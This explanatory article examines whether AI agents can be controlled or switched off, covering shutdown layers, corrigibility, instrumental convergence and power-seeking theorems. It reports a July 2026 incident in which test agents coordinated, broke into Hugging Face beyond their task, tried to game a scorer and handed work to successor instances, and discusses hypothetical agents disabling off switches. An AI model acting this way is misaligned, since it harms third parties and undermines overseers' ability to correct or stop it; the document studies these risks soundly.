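# Whether advanced AI agents could be controlled or switched off

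## What does it mean to control an AI system or switch it off?

Controlling an artificial intelligence (AI) system means being able to direct, correct and stop it. Since the 1950s, some scientists have worried that people might lose control of machines that pursue goals. Such a machine might prevent people from switching it off, or it might run in too many places for anyone to do so. Some critics argue that the language models behind today's AI products are not agents with goals. Others point out that people already live with markets and bureaucracies, which nobody can switch off either. Both replies depend on what one takes the system to be and what one means by switching it off, and everyday language is vague about both.

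### From a language model to an agent

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Suppose a traveller asks one for the cheapest way to get from Leeds to Lisbon in March. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. After that, nothing runs for the traveller until the next message arrives.

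The calculation uses a fixed set of numbers, the model's weights, set by training. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Each running copy is called an instance, and a popular model has many running at once. Some companies keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send text and get text back, while others publish the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download.

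Now the traveller asks the same model to book the trip, with flights and three nights in a hotel, for under £600. The model cannot do this alone, since it produces only text. The company wraps it in a harness, software that supplies tools, memory and permission to act, which here means a browser and a payment card. The weights are the same ones that answered the question about Lisbon. The model produces a line of text requesting an airline's page, and the harness opens the page and adds its contents to the text. The model then produces the next request, to fill in a form, and the loop continues, perhaps for hundreds of steps, until the trip is booked or the money runs out. Model and harness together make up an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and responding to their results. Scholars dispute whether an LLM run in this way is an agent in any richer sense.

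The split between model and harness affects how an agent can be stopped. A model asked to send an email only outputs a request, as the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop*, and only the program that holds the email account can send it. Similarly, the harness holds the payment card, so whoever controls the harness can block the card no matter what text the model produces. But the split also means that there is more than one part to stop, and the parts often run on different firms' machines.

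### What a shutdown ends, and what it leaves running

Suppose the agent has misread the dates and is buying seats for the wrong month. The traveller presses "stop", and the harness interrupts the task by sending no further requests to the model. But if the harness submitted the hotel form a second earlier, the hotel has a booking and the card has a charge. Perez counts messages, orders, payments and changed records among the effects that no interruption undoes, wherever in the system it occurs. Stopping partway can also leave the traveller with a paid flight and nowhere to sleep. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop procedure that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state". Its drafters probably didn't have booking agents in mind, and the Act doesn't define a safe state.

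The operator can go a little further by ending the instance, which closes the running copy of the model. But the harness may have saved the conversation and a list of remaining tasks. If the operator has set it to recover from crashes, it will start a new instance, pass on the notes and continue buying. Or the agent may have delegated the hotel to a second agent, which is still running. Neither case requires any resistance from the agent, only ordinary software that finishes jobs as its designers intended.

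The company behind the model could instead withdraw the service. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern models in use, lists options of increasing severity: a provider can slow down access, suspend one customer, retire one version of a model, or close the whole platform. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Any trip agent built on Fable 5 would have stopped getting answers, unless its harness could switch to another company's model. Anthropic kept the models' weights while the service was closed, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

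The physical way to switch off an AI system is to cut the power to a data centre. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article for *Scientific American*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable. It would stop every instance in the building, along with everything else running there. But the same service may have a second data centre, and the harness may be on another firm's servers. Perez notes that a sudden loss of power can also corrupt the logs, and in the traveller's case those logs are the record of which bookings went through.

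Removing every copy of a model is much harder. The developer would have to delete the weights from its own servers, its backups and any cloud company that hosts them, and for an open-weight model nobody has a list of who downloaded it. Vermeer told Hall that stopping a system on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do". Legislators have mostly not tried to require it. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a "full shutdown" as covering the training run, the model and only those derivatives that the developer controlled. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut a system down. It would also require them to preserve the weights when the government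 orders a stop, presumably because investigators would want them.

A more drastic measure does not necessarily include the milder ones. Deleting every copy of the model would not refund the flight, for example, while a person could cancel the flight just by calling the airline. The claim that people can always unplug an AI system, or that they never could, therefore has no definite meaning until one knows which of these measures the speaker has in mind.

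### Resistance, means and willingness

Thorstad (2026) remarks in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a natural objection to fears about powerful AI is that people could just shut down a misbehaving agent. The objection combines three claims, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

One meaning of "can be switched off" is that the system would not resist. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls an artificial agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when people want it to, and gives DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero as an example. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and has no way to prevent them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. Thornley then imagines a robot that has a goal, knows about its off switch and can interfere with the switch. Whether this robot shuts down also depends on its goal. Such an agent might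 disable the switch, make promises or threats, copy itself to new servers or block access to its power source.

The trip agent falls somewhere between the two. Its training text contains plenty about switching off computers, and it can rent a server with a payment card. But a browser does not normally give it access to its own weights, so it could not copy them to that server. Researchers who test for shutdown resistance look at behaviour, whatever the cause. An agent that keeps booking because it misread the stop message has failed to stop, as has one that schemed to continue. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for instance, offers a way to insert a shutdown request into recorded runs of agents and see whether they comply.

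Another claim is that people have the means to control an AI system or switch it off. Whether they do depends largely on facts unrelated to the model's dispositions. If thousands of strangers have downloaded a model and want it running, it may be impossible to stop, even if it is perfectly docile. A model that writes pages of defiance may be easy to stop because, as Perez observes, such output has no effect until the program around the model carries it out.

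The objection also assumes that somebody would act. Perez describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026 and was trapped when his clothing caught in the steps. A marked, working stop button was beside him, but riders went past for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, and he died ten days later. With AI, stopping also costs money. Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch is easy to build, the incentives discourage using it. Perez asks who has the authority to stop a system, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. These questions arise even in the small case, where the traveller is allowed to stop the agent but is asleep, and the airline can see forty odd purchases but has no authority over the agent.

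The claims interact. An agent could undermine people's ability to stop it by copying itself to new servers, and their willingness to stop it by making promises or threats. But evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for another. A laboratory test in which a model sabotages a shutdown script is evidence about whether models resist shutdown, but it doesn't show that the operator could not have cut the power. Similarly, the fact that a firm with millions of paying customers can cut the power is weak evidence that it would.

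### Control without stopping

Most of the time the traveller wants to redirect the agent rather than stop it, such as by correcting the month, lowering the budget or ruling out a flight at five in the morning. Control in this wider sense includes getting the agent to follow a new instruction partway through a task, finding out what it has done so far, and having it correct its mistakes. An agent that halted instantly on every request could still be hard to control in this sense, for example if it reported spending £540 when it had spent £900.

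People would like such an agent to accept or assist correction and shutdown by those responsible for it, a disposition usually called corrigibility. Thorstad sets out the definition that Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as the system changes. Thornley uses a narrower notion but also requires that the agent otherwise pursue its goals competently, which rules out inert objects such as bricks.

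People can also lose control of a system by stopping it. Perez points out that a chemical plant's normal operation keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and that an abrupt halt can release all three, so trained operators have to shut it down in a set order. Similarly, SB 1047 called for AI developers to consider whether a full shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

A machine can be out of control in one sense even when people can easily switch it off. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) described draughts-playing programs that learned to beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, wrote that the programs had escaped their maker's "completely effective control". Their maker could no longer foresee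 their moves, though anyone could still have turned the machines off.

### Turing, Wiener and the coffee robot

Nine years earlier, Alan Turing (1951) raised the possibility that machines might come to think more intelligently than people, in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May. He said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", humanity as a species should feel "greatly humbled". He mentioned turning off the power as a concession, without saying whether it would work. He then compared the situation to the humiliation of being overtaken by the pig or the rat, and guessed that the new danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. In another talk from about the same time, he said that people should expect the machines to take control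 at some stage.

The better-known warning, in Wiener's 1960 article, is that anyone using a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it" should be quite sure that the purpose put into it is the one its makers really want. Wiener explains in the same sentence that the machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to step in before it is over. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, left out this explanation when quoting the sentence in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). Russell left it out again in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* and changed "efficiently interfere" to "interfere effectively".

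Wiener describes a machine that does not resist its owner, but whose owner is too slow and knows too little to switch it off in time: "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He compares this with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot stand because they cannot sense where their limbs are. He also gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Even with a working switch, its owner would go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

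Russell's coffee robot example adds the possibility that a machine would resist being switched off. In the 2016 article, Russell imagines a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee, and argues that it would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch so that nobody could interrupt the errand. On a slide from January 2017, just after quoting Turing, Russell (2017) wrote "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and a later slide by Russell adds the conclusion that the robot must therefore disable the switch. The argument doesn't require a survival instinct, because being switched off is bad for the robot only in that it prevents the coffee from arriving. Russell credits the underlying point to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro and uses it to call Turing's reliance on the off switch "misplaced", which is a little harsh because Turing mentioned the switch only in a subordinate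 clause.

The robot in the example has a single goal and nothing to weigh against it, whereas the trip agent has an instruction in English, a spending limit, and a network trained to continue text and then to be helpful. Russell's argument applies to the systems companies run today only to the extent that this combination gives them the kind of goal on which the argument depends.

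## Are present language models agents?

Russell's argument applies only to a machine that has a goal. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, March 2025) argues that large language models are not such machines and that making them bigger will not change this. The paper, by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans, makes a more careful argument than the usual remark that the models only predict words.

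### A library that answers in sentences

According to the article, a large model's abilities come from an enormous body of human writing, which it holds in a compressed and imperfect summary. People use the model to retrieve, rearrange and restyle what others wrote. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the workers whom companies pay to rate the model's answers. Writing, print and internet search also gave people access to what others knew. The article adds that markets and bureaucracies do this too, since a price or an official statistic condenses the knowledge of many people.

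Gopnik, who has studied how small children learn for forty years, calls it a category mistake to think of a large model as an intelligent agent. A category mistake assigns a thing to a kind it could not belong to, as if one asked what the number seven weighs. Gopnik likes to ask whether she or the Berkeley library knows more. As she explained to Eagleman (2025), in *What if AI is not actually intelligent?*, the library contains far more than she could hold in her head, but only she is the sort of thing that can know, and she learns some of what she knows by consulting the library.

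A library also never experiments, as young children do. Gopnik has a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs, lifts and turns things over, and many of his attempts get him no avocado. Gopnik's research suggests that children who get into everything like this are collecting data to revise their beliefs.

The *Science* article describes agents, such as humans and other animals, as perceiving and acting on a changing world, building models of it, revising those models as evidence comes in, and forming new goals. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine could not do the same. But they regard such machines as hypothetical, and they do not expect "scaling" (adding data and computing power to today's designs) to produce them.

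This is partly a claim about what an agent is and partly about what existed in March 2025. The description of agents is still good, but the claim about existing systems has become dated, some parts much faster than others.

### Acting on a changing world and learning how it works

An LLM that answers a question about flights to Lisbon doesn't act on anything, but an agent that books the trip does, and it has to respond if the fare goes up between two steps. Agents built on language models were already in use when the *Science* article appeared. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025), which appeared a month earlier, lists finance, software engineering and healthcare among the fields that used them.

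Gopnik would probably object that using a computer is different from acting in the physical world. She told Cowen, in *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, that a giant gap separates language models from robotics, and that two-year-olds are on the robotics side because they handle real objects. This is a serious point about intelligence, but it matters less for control, because actions taken through a browser, such as booking a hotel room, still spend real money.

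It is harder to tell from a booking whether these systems can build and revise models of an unfamiliar world, because travel websites are common in the training text. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test close to a laboratory version of the avocado example. The test uses turn-based games with no instructions or stated objective. The player has to work out the rules by trying things, decide what would count as success and plan how to achieve it. People can solve all of the games, but the leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026, which fitted the view in *Science* fairly well.

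The fit did not last, because scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose far above 1%. *Results*, a table kept by ARC Prize, which runs the test, shows OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in early July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% two weeks later, and GPT-6 at 99.95% at the beginning of September. In November GPT-6.2 reached 100% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 99.1%. OpenAI's top scores depend on a harness that suits its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness, which is the same for every company.

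How the models play is more informative than their scores. ARC Prize describes GPT-6 Astra playing a maze game with guards and moving patrols, in a setup that let it run its own code. It first wrote a program to find a route through the maze, then added one for combat, one for the patrols, and one that checked its predictions against what it observed. This fits any definition of "building and revising a model of the world" that refers to something an observer could see. In OpenAI's preferred harness, the model needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, so it did not succeed by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

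The games are still small worlds, each with unchanging rules and a fixed end. ARC Prize says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world and that a perfect score would not prove human-level general intelligence. But playing them takes more than stored information, since even a very large library cannot do it.

Farrell and colleagues may still be right that scaling alone would not have produced this, because companies did more than scale. In 2025 Gopnik described reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the results, as a really different approach from an LLM. Developers now use it extensively to train LLMs, rewarding them for completing tasks. They also build harnesses that save a model's work from one step to the next.

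### New goals and new ideas

There is less evidence that language models form new goals. *ARC-AGI-3* lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests and defines it as identifying desirable future states without explicit instructions. But the designers of each game decided in advance what counts as winning, so the player discovers an existing goal rather than forming a new one. The trip agent gets its goal from the traveller. It sets itself smaller goals along the way, such as finding a hotel near the station, and drops them when the trip is booked. Neither example shows a system adopting a new goal independently, as a person does when they decide to learn the cello.

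Gopnik puts more weight on a related ability, finding out something new. When Cowen objected in October 2025 that reasoning models were already proving theorems, she replied that they pick up patterns in the steps people have used to solve problems and reproduce them elsewhere. She said she would be impressed if they designed experiments that revealed something nobody around them knew. Cowen answered that they already did this in biology. Gopnik was unpersuaded and compared the models to a child in a multiplication class who has learned the formula. Cowen then said that they beat most economists at problems he had just made up, and Gopnik asked whether they would reach a novel insight about economics or only use the tools economists already have.

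Proving new theorems, however deep, would not meet her test, because a proof, unlike an experiment, requires no contact with the world, and she thinks these systems lack that contact. She likes the joke that they are the revenge of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, because they turn text into more text without ever quite touching the reality outside it. The ARC-AGI-3 results weaken this complaint, since a player has to try things and learn from what happens, though only inside a game.

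Gopnik also doubts that the models can tell a good new idea from a bad one. She told Eagleman that turning up a model's randomness makes its answers more varied, but the model does not then judge which answers make sense. Small children can both come up with varied ideas and judge which make sense. A four-year-old wondered why the clock on the Berkeley campus's bell tower was so high up, and concluded that it must be to stop the students and the children from breaking it, which is a sensible explanation that few adults would think of.

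The *Science* article argues that we should expect models to struggle with novelty because training makes them accurate on average, so they do best in situations that are common in their data and worst in those that are rare or new. Models do have this tendency, but GPT-6 Astra did well in unfamiliar games, which suggests that a model in a good harness can partly overcome it.

The critics' doubts about originality date from 2025 and need testing on newer models. Their doubts about goals are better supported, since present systems mostly get their goals from others. But thinking up goals and pursuing them are different abilities, and an incident in July 2026 produced an unusually detailed record of the second.

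### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

That month OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent has to break into one assigned program through one assigned flaw. Errors in the test made some tasks impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose site people use to share AI models and data. They reached the company's private records and repositories.

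Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The transcripts include the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, so the investigators could compare the agents' actions with their stated reasons. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in how the test's automatic scorer worked, and 89 hoped to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Learning about the scorer seems to have been the main motive for most of them. Many had concluded that they could not complete their tasks honestly, and they wanted to know how to get a passing score anyway.

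The agents were also wrong about the scorer. They inferred from a published paper on the test that the scorer would check whether they had obtained their answers by the intended means, but it did not. Within hours of their first messages, they had found a way to cheat that would have passed, and they then spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist. This is a problem for the library comparison. We can explain the extra days of work by saying that the agents were trying to pass and falsely believed that the simple cheat would fail. It is hard to see how else to explain that work if the agents had nothing that functioned like a goal or a belief.

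The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another noted that the break-in was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These concerns occasionally changed what they did. One agent declined to take part, and another vetoed a peer's proposal to email a real researcher for access, and the peer dropped the idea. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

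Some agents sacrificed their own chances of success by ending their runs early or risking a crash to produce information that only the other agents could use. Of the 100 agents that joined, 21 gave helping their peers as a reason. OpenAI had told the agents to solve their tasks and had not told them to help each other, so helping each other is the closest thing in the record to a new goal. It may also be an existing goal applied in a new setting, since companies train these models to be helpful. The effort continued after individual instances ended. The agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to a newly started agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the new agent then directed hundreds of others.

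The motives are uncertain because Wijk and colleagues had AI systems sort the transcripts and did not have time to check the sorting closely, and because what a model writes before acting may not be what produces the action. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. In a short summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model he names, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The incident is therefore better evidence of what a laboratory can produce than of how ordinary products, such as shopping assistants, behave.

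A defender of the *Science* article could add that the agents sounded like characters in a story. One of them wrote "We've found other agents!", and the training text includes many stories about robots who find each other. The behaviour may have come from those stories, but Hugging Face still had to lock the agents out.

### The model, the harness and the matter of degree

One way to settle the dispute is to say that the two sides are talking about different things. A model by itself is a file of numbers, not an agent, but it becomes an agent when it runs in a harness that gives it tools, a task and a record of what it has done. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this, because they show how much performance depends on the harness. The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its reasoning between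 requests. Its predecessor had done badly in the official harness because its reasoning was lost after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI argued that no benchmark measures a model alone, which is correct, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

On this view, Farrell and colleagues are right about the model, but their conclusion doesn't apply to the products. Switching off a product would mean stopping the running loop, not the stored weights.

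Perrier and Bennett think that a harness is not enough. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. It can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a small change in wording can greatly alter its answer. It also receives everything from the world as text. Memory and tools hide these features but don't remove them, so it is unclear where such an agent begins and ends, or whether the agent that resumes tomorrow is the same one that paused today. Ordinary agents don't have this problem, because a person has a body, and even a company has a legal identity that persists while its staff change.

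The Hugging Face agents had all of these peculiarities. Hundreds of runs of the same few models gave themselves names, took over each other's work and sometimes had identical assignments. Uncertainty about which instance counts as "the agent" is a reason to doubt that these systems are agents, but it also makes them harder to switch off, because it is unclear which instance to stop.

Perrier and Bennett also mention accounts on which agency comes in degrees, though they doubt that language model agents do well on any account of agency. The evidence fits a scale better than a yes or no. MuZero pursues victory in a board game and has no information about anything else. The trip agent pursues a booking for an hour, through pop-ups and sold-out flights. The agents in July pursued a single aim for days and changed their approach many times. A dog is more of an agent than any of these systems in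 some respects, such as having wants that nobody assigned to it, and much less of one in others. Systems can then be compared by how long they persist, how many kinds of obstacle they can get round, and how much of the world they can affect, all of which engineers can measure.

Farrell and Shalizi have since restated their position, largely unchanged, in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". In their view, AI, like markets and bureaucracies before it, has nothing that could reasonably be called intentionality. They also argue that LLMs are not optimisers. An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights during training, but it doesn't follow that the finished model maximises anything. They also cite research by Alexander Hägele and others on models turning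 into "hot messes" as they continue to reason.

The July transcripts partly support that last point. Many agents had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them, some made confident predictions that turned out false, and their attempts to coordinate sometimes broke down into conflict. They never found the general method of fooling the scorer that they were looking for. A messy agent is less likely to carry out a long and delicate plan, but it can still do damage along the way, and being messy doesn't make it stop when told to.

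If "self-motivated" means having motives that nobody else supplied, no present system clearly qualifies. Russell's coffee robot doesn't qualify either, even though it is the standard example of a machine that would disable its off switch.

### Whether only living things have purposes

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, requires even more of an agent. In an article for the Internet Governance Project, he argues that machines cannot become truly autonomous because they have no values of their own, so people have to tell them what to value and how much. He thinks it makes sense to attribute preferences only to living things, and that being alive matters more here than being conscious. To act against its program, he says, a machine would need physical autonomy, the ability to program itself, a built-in survival instinct and the ability to reproduce. In his view, greater intelligence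 brings a machine no closer to any of these. Since viruses and cockroaches compete successfully with people without being intelligent, Mueller thinks governments should worry about biotechnology laboratories rather than computers, which he notes have an on-off switch.

Part of this is sound, because AI systems depend on electricity, chips and buildings that people maintain, and an organism that feeds itself would be much harder to get rid of. Mueller's insistence on looking for the humans behind the machine is also useful. OpenAI chose to run tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, and calling them autonomous does not reduce the company's responsibility.

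The step from borrowed purposes to reliable control is weaker. Mueller's example of a machine with a given purpose is a guided missile, which homes in on the target its user chose. The missile values nothing, but that does not help a user who realises the target is wrong. Mueller also describes software as instructions that humans give to machines. This fits a harness fairly well but an LLM badly, because training sets the model's weights and no programmer specifies what it will do with an impossible task. The agents in July did not have to be alive to act in ways their makers had not intended. They had been instructed to pass a test and had a disposition, which nobody had deliberately given them, to pursue that goal beyond the limits of the task.

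Mueller could reply that this is a human error, like an accident with a high-speed train, and he does say that stored human intelligence can get out of control in a way that makes it look autonomous. This leaves little disagreement about switching off, since both sides accept that a machine may do harm that nobody ordered and that somebody will then want to stop it. They still differ over whether to call the machine an agent and whom to blame.

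### Why behaviour matters here and consciousness does not

Whether an AI system is an agent is a separate question from whether it has experiences, though people often confuse the two. A sleepwalker can unlock a door and walk into the street, perhaps without being aware of any of it, and someone still has to stop them. Conscious beings can also be easy to control, like a passenger who gets off the bus when the driver asks. An agent that saves its notes and starts a fresh copy of itself whenever the operator ends the old one is equally hard to stop whether or not it has experiences. If AI systems do have experiences, that could matter a great deal to whether it is right to switch them off, but it would not show whether people are able to.

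The marks of agency in the *Science* article usefully describe what a system does, and none of them refers to awareness. Some matter more than others for shutdown. To obstruct a shutdown on purpose, a system needs a goal, knowledge of the off switch and a way to interfere with it, all of which Thornley's imagined robot had. The knowledge and the means depend on modelling the world and acting on it, the abilities for which the evidence has changed fastest since March 2025. The critics' case is still strongest on forming new goals, but a system does not need that ability to obstruct a shutdown, because a goal that somebody typed in is enough.

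Even so, a system could have both abilities and never use them against its operators. The trip agent might predict that stopping will leave the hotel unbooked, and still stop when an operator presses "stop". Whether it stops depends on how it weighs the unfinished task against the instruction to abandon it, and we can't infer that from calling it an agent.

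## Why might a capable agent resist being switched off?

Russell's coffee robot illustrates a more general argument. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that an agent with any of a wide range of goals has reason to stay in operation. Since then, computer scientists have tried to prove versions of the argument, and philosophers have criticised both the argument and the proofs.

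### Instrumental convergence and a worked example

Bostrom's thesis, known as instrumental convergence, is that some means serve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring technology and resources. Applied to shutdown, the argument runs as follows:

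1. The agent has a final goal and chooses whatever makes achieving that goal most likely.
2. For a wide range of final goals and situations, the agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it stays in operation.
3. So an agent with one of these goals will tend to keep itself in operation.
4. A shutdown would end its operation, so it will tend to avoid shutdown if it can.

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1 to an agent and not finishing is worth 0. There is a 0.3 chance that someone will switch the agent off before it finishes. The agent could interfere, perhaps by disabling a script, which would cut the chance to 0.05. Interfering would raise its expected value from 0.7 to 0.95, before subtracting the drawbacks of interfering. It therefore interferes if those drawbacks total less than 0.25. They include the time and computing power used, the risk of getting caught, and any aversion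 to tampering that the agent acquired in training.

The example so far treats being off as worthless to the agent. Suppose instead that the agent places some value on being off. The gain from interfering is then 0.25 times the difference between the value of finishing and the value of being off. If being off is worth 0.8, the gain shrinks to 0.05, and a small downside to interfering is enough to deter the agent. If being off is worth as much as finishing, the agent gains nothing by interfering. If it is worth more, the agent does better by getting itself switched off. Most disputes about shutdown concern one of these quantities.

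The example also measures progress towards a goal by the probability of achieving it, though progress could be measured in other ways. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments of this kind depend on some such account of what it means to promote a goal.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

The step from line 2 to line 3 is weaker than it looks, because something can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help him achieve his ends but would take more time than he thinks the money is worth. A machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse by stopping to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

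Some people reply that these costs will shrink as machines become more capable. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is already assuming something about what the agent wants. This answer is only partly convincing, because a more skilled agent can usually disable a script faster and with less risk of getting caught, which probably does lower those costs. But an agent's aversion to disabling the script need not weaken as it gets better at doing so.

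Line 1 is also too simple, because an agent may have many goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) observes that money would serve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. In the worked example, concerns like these count against interfering. If the agent gives disobeying its operator a penalty of 0.3, it leaves the script alone, but if the penalty is 0.1, it disables the script. We can't tell which of these agents we have just from knowing that staying on is useful for the task. Thorstad argues that we also need to know what else the agent cares about and how much.

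Agents might still resist shutdown despite this objection, since the other goals may be weak or missing. But the objection does show that the informal argument needs a premise about what goals agents have. The formal results are attempts to supply that premise or to do without it.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to do without it by considering all possible goals together. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, which divides the world into a finite number of states. At each step, the agent chooses an action that takes it to another state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

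Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is "off", and cares only about its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states. The agent does best by shutting down in 6 of them, where "off" has the highest reward, and by staying on in the other 18. These counts are the same for any four different rewards, because we compare only rearrangements of the same rewards. If the agent had a thousand other states to settle in, shutting down would be best in only one arrangement in 1,001.

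Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for environments that meet certain structural conditions. They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one fixed screen, whereas a surviving player can still reach thousands of other situations. So if we keep the rules but rearrange which situations earn which scores, most arrangements favour staying alive, even though few resemble the real scoring.

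They also defined an agent's power in a given state, roughly as its ability to achieve a range of goals from there. The formula is:

power = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (best achievable total reward − reward of the current state)

The formula averages over possible reward functions. The discount rate, γ, is a number below 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. The formula subtracts the current state's reward because the agent had no control over where it started. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

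Turner and colleagues' theorems identify conditions under which keeping options open is usually optimal. This does not follow from this definition of power alone. In one small environment they built, the move that led to more power was optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

Their paper acknowledges that its results cover optimal policies in finite worlds, while real tasks often hide part of the situation from the agent and trained systems are rarely optimal. It also acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the actual goal is not an arbitrary rearrangement. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has also argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, which is a reason for caution about applying any of this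 theory to them.

Thorstad tests the counting method by changing how the model represents being off. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so people could make agents safe just by offering them Dreamland. The natural response is that a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep is much the same in every state, and would value them all about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this response, but it undermines the original argument, because the number of states is then no longer much help in predicting what the agent will do.

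He also asks why the rearranged goals should matter, since an agent pursues the goal it has. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her. But upbringing and experience don't assign values by shuffling them, so the swap doesn't show that the first person was lucky to turn out decent. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but it doesn't make that person more dangerous.

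A defender of Turner and colleagues can reply that they were describing what to expect from an arbitrary goal when nothing else is known, and that designers may find it hard to specify a goal that does not reward harmful power-seeking. This is reasonable, but it makes the theorem a starting point that should be revised using what is known about an agent's training. The dispute is about whether the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged goals. That depends on its training, which the model does not include.

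### Agents with random desires

Gallow asks what an agent would do if its desires were random. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who assigns a number to every complete way the world might turn out. We know nothing about these numbers, so we have no reason to expect her to value one outcome more than another. Gallow proves that, for any two options in a single decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. If she can only leave her off switch alone or disable it, she is equally likely to do either. If she has three options, such as leaving the switch alone, disabling it or pressing it herself, she has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing each.

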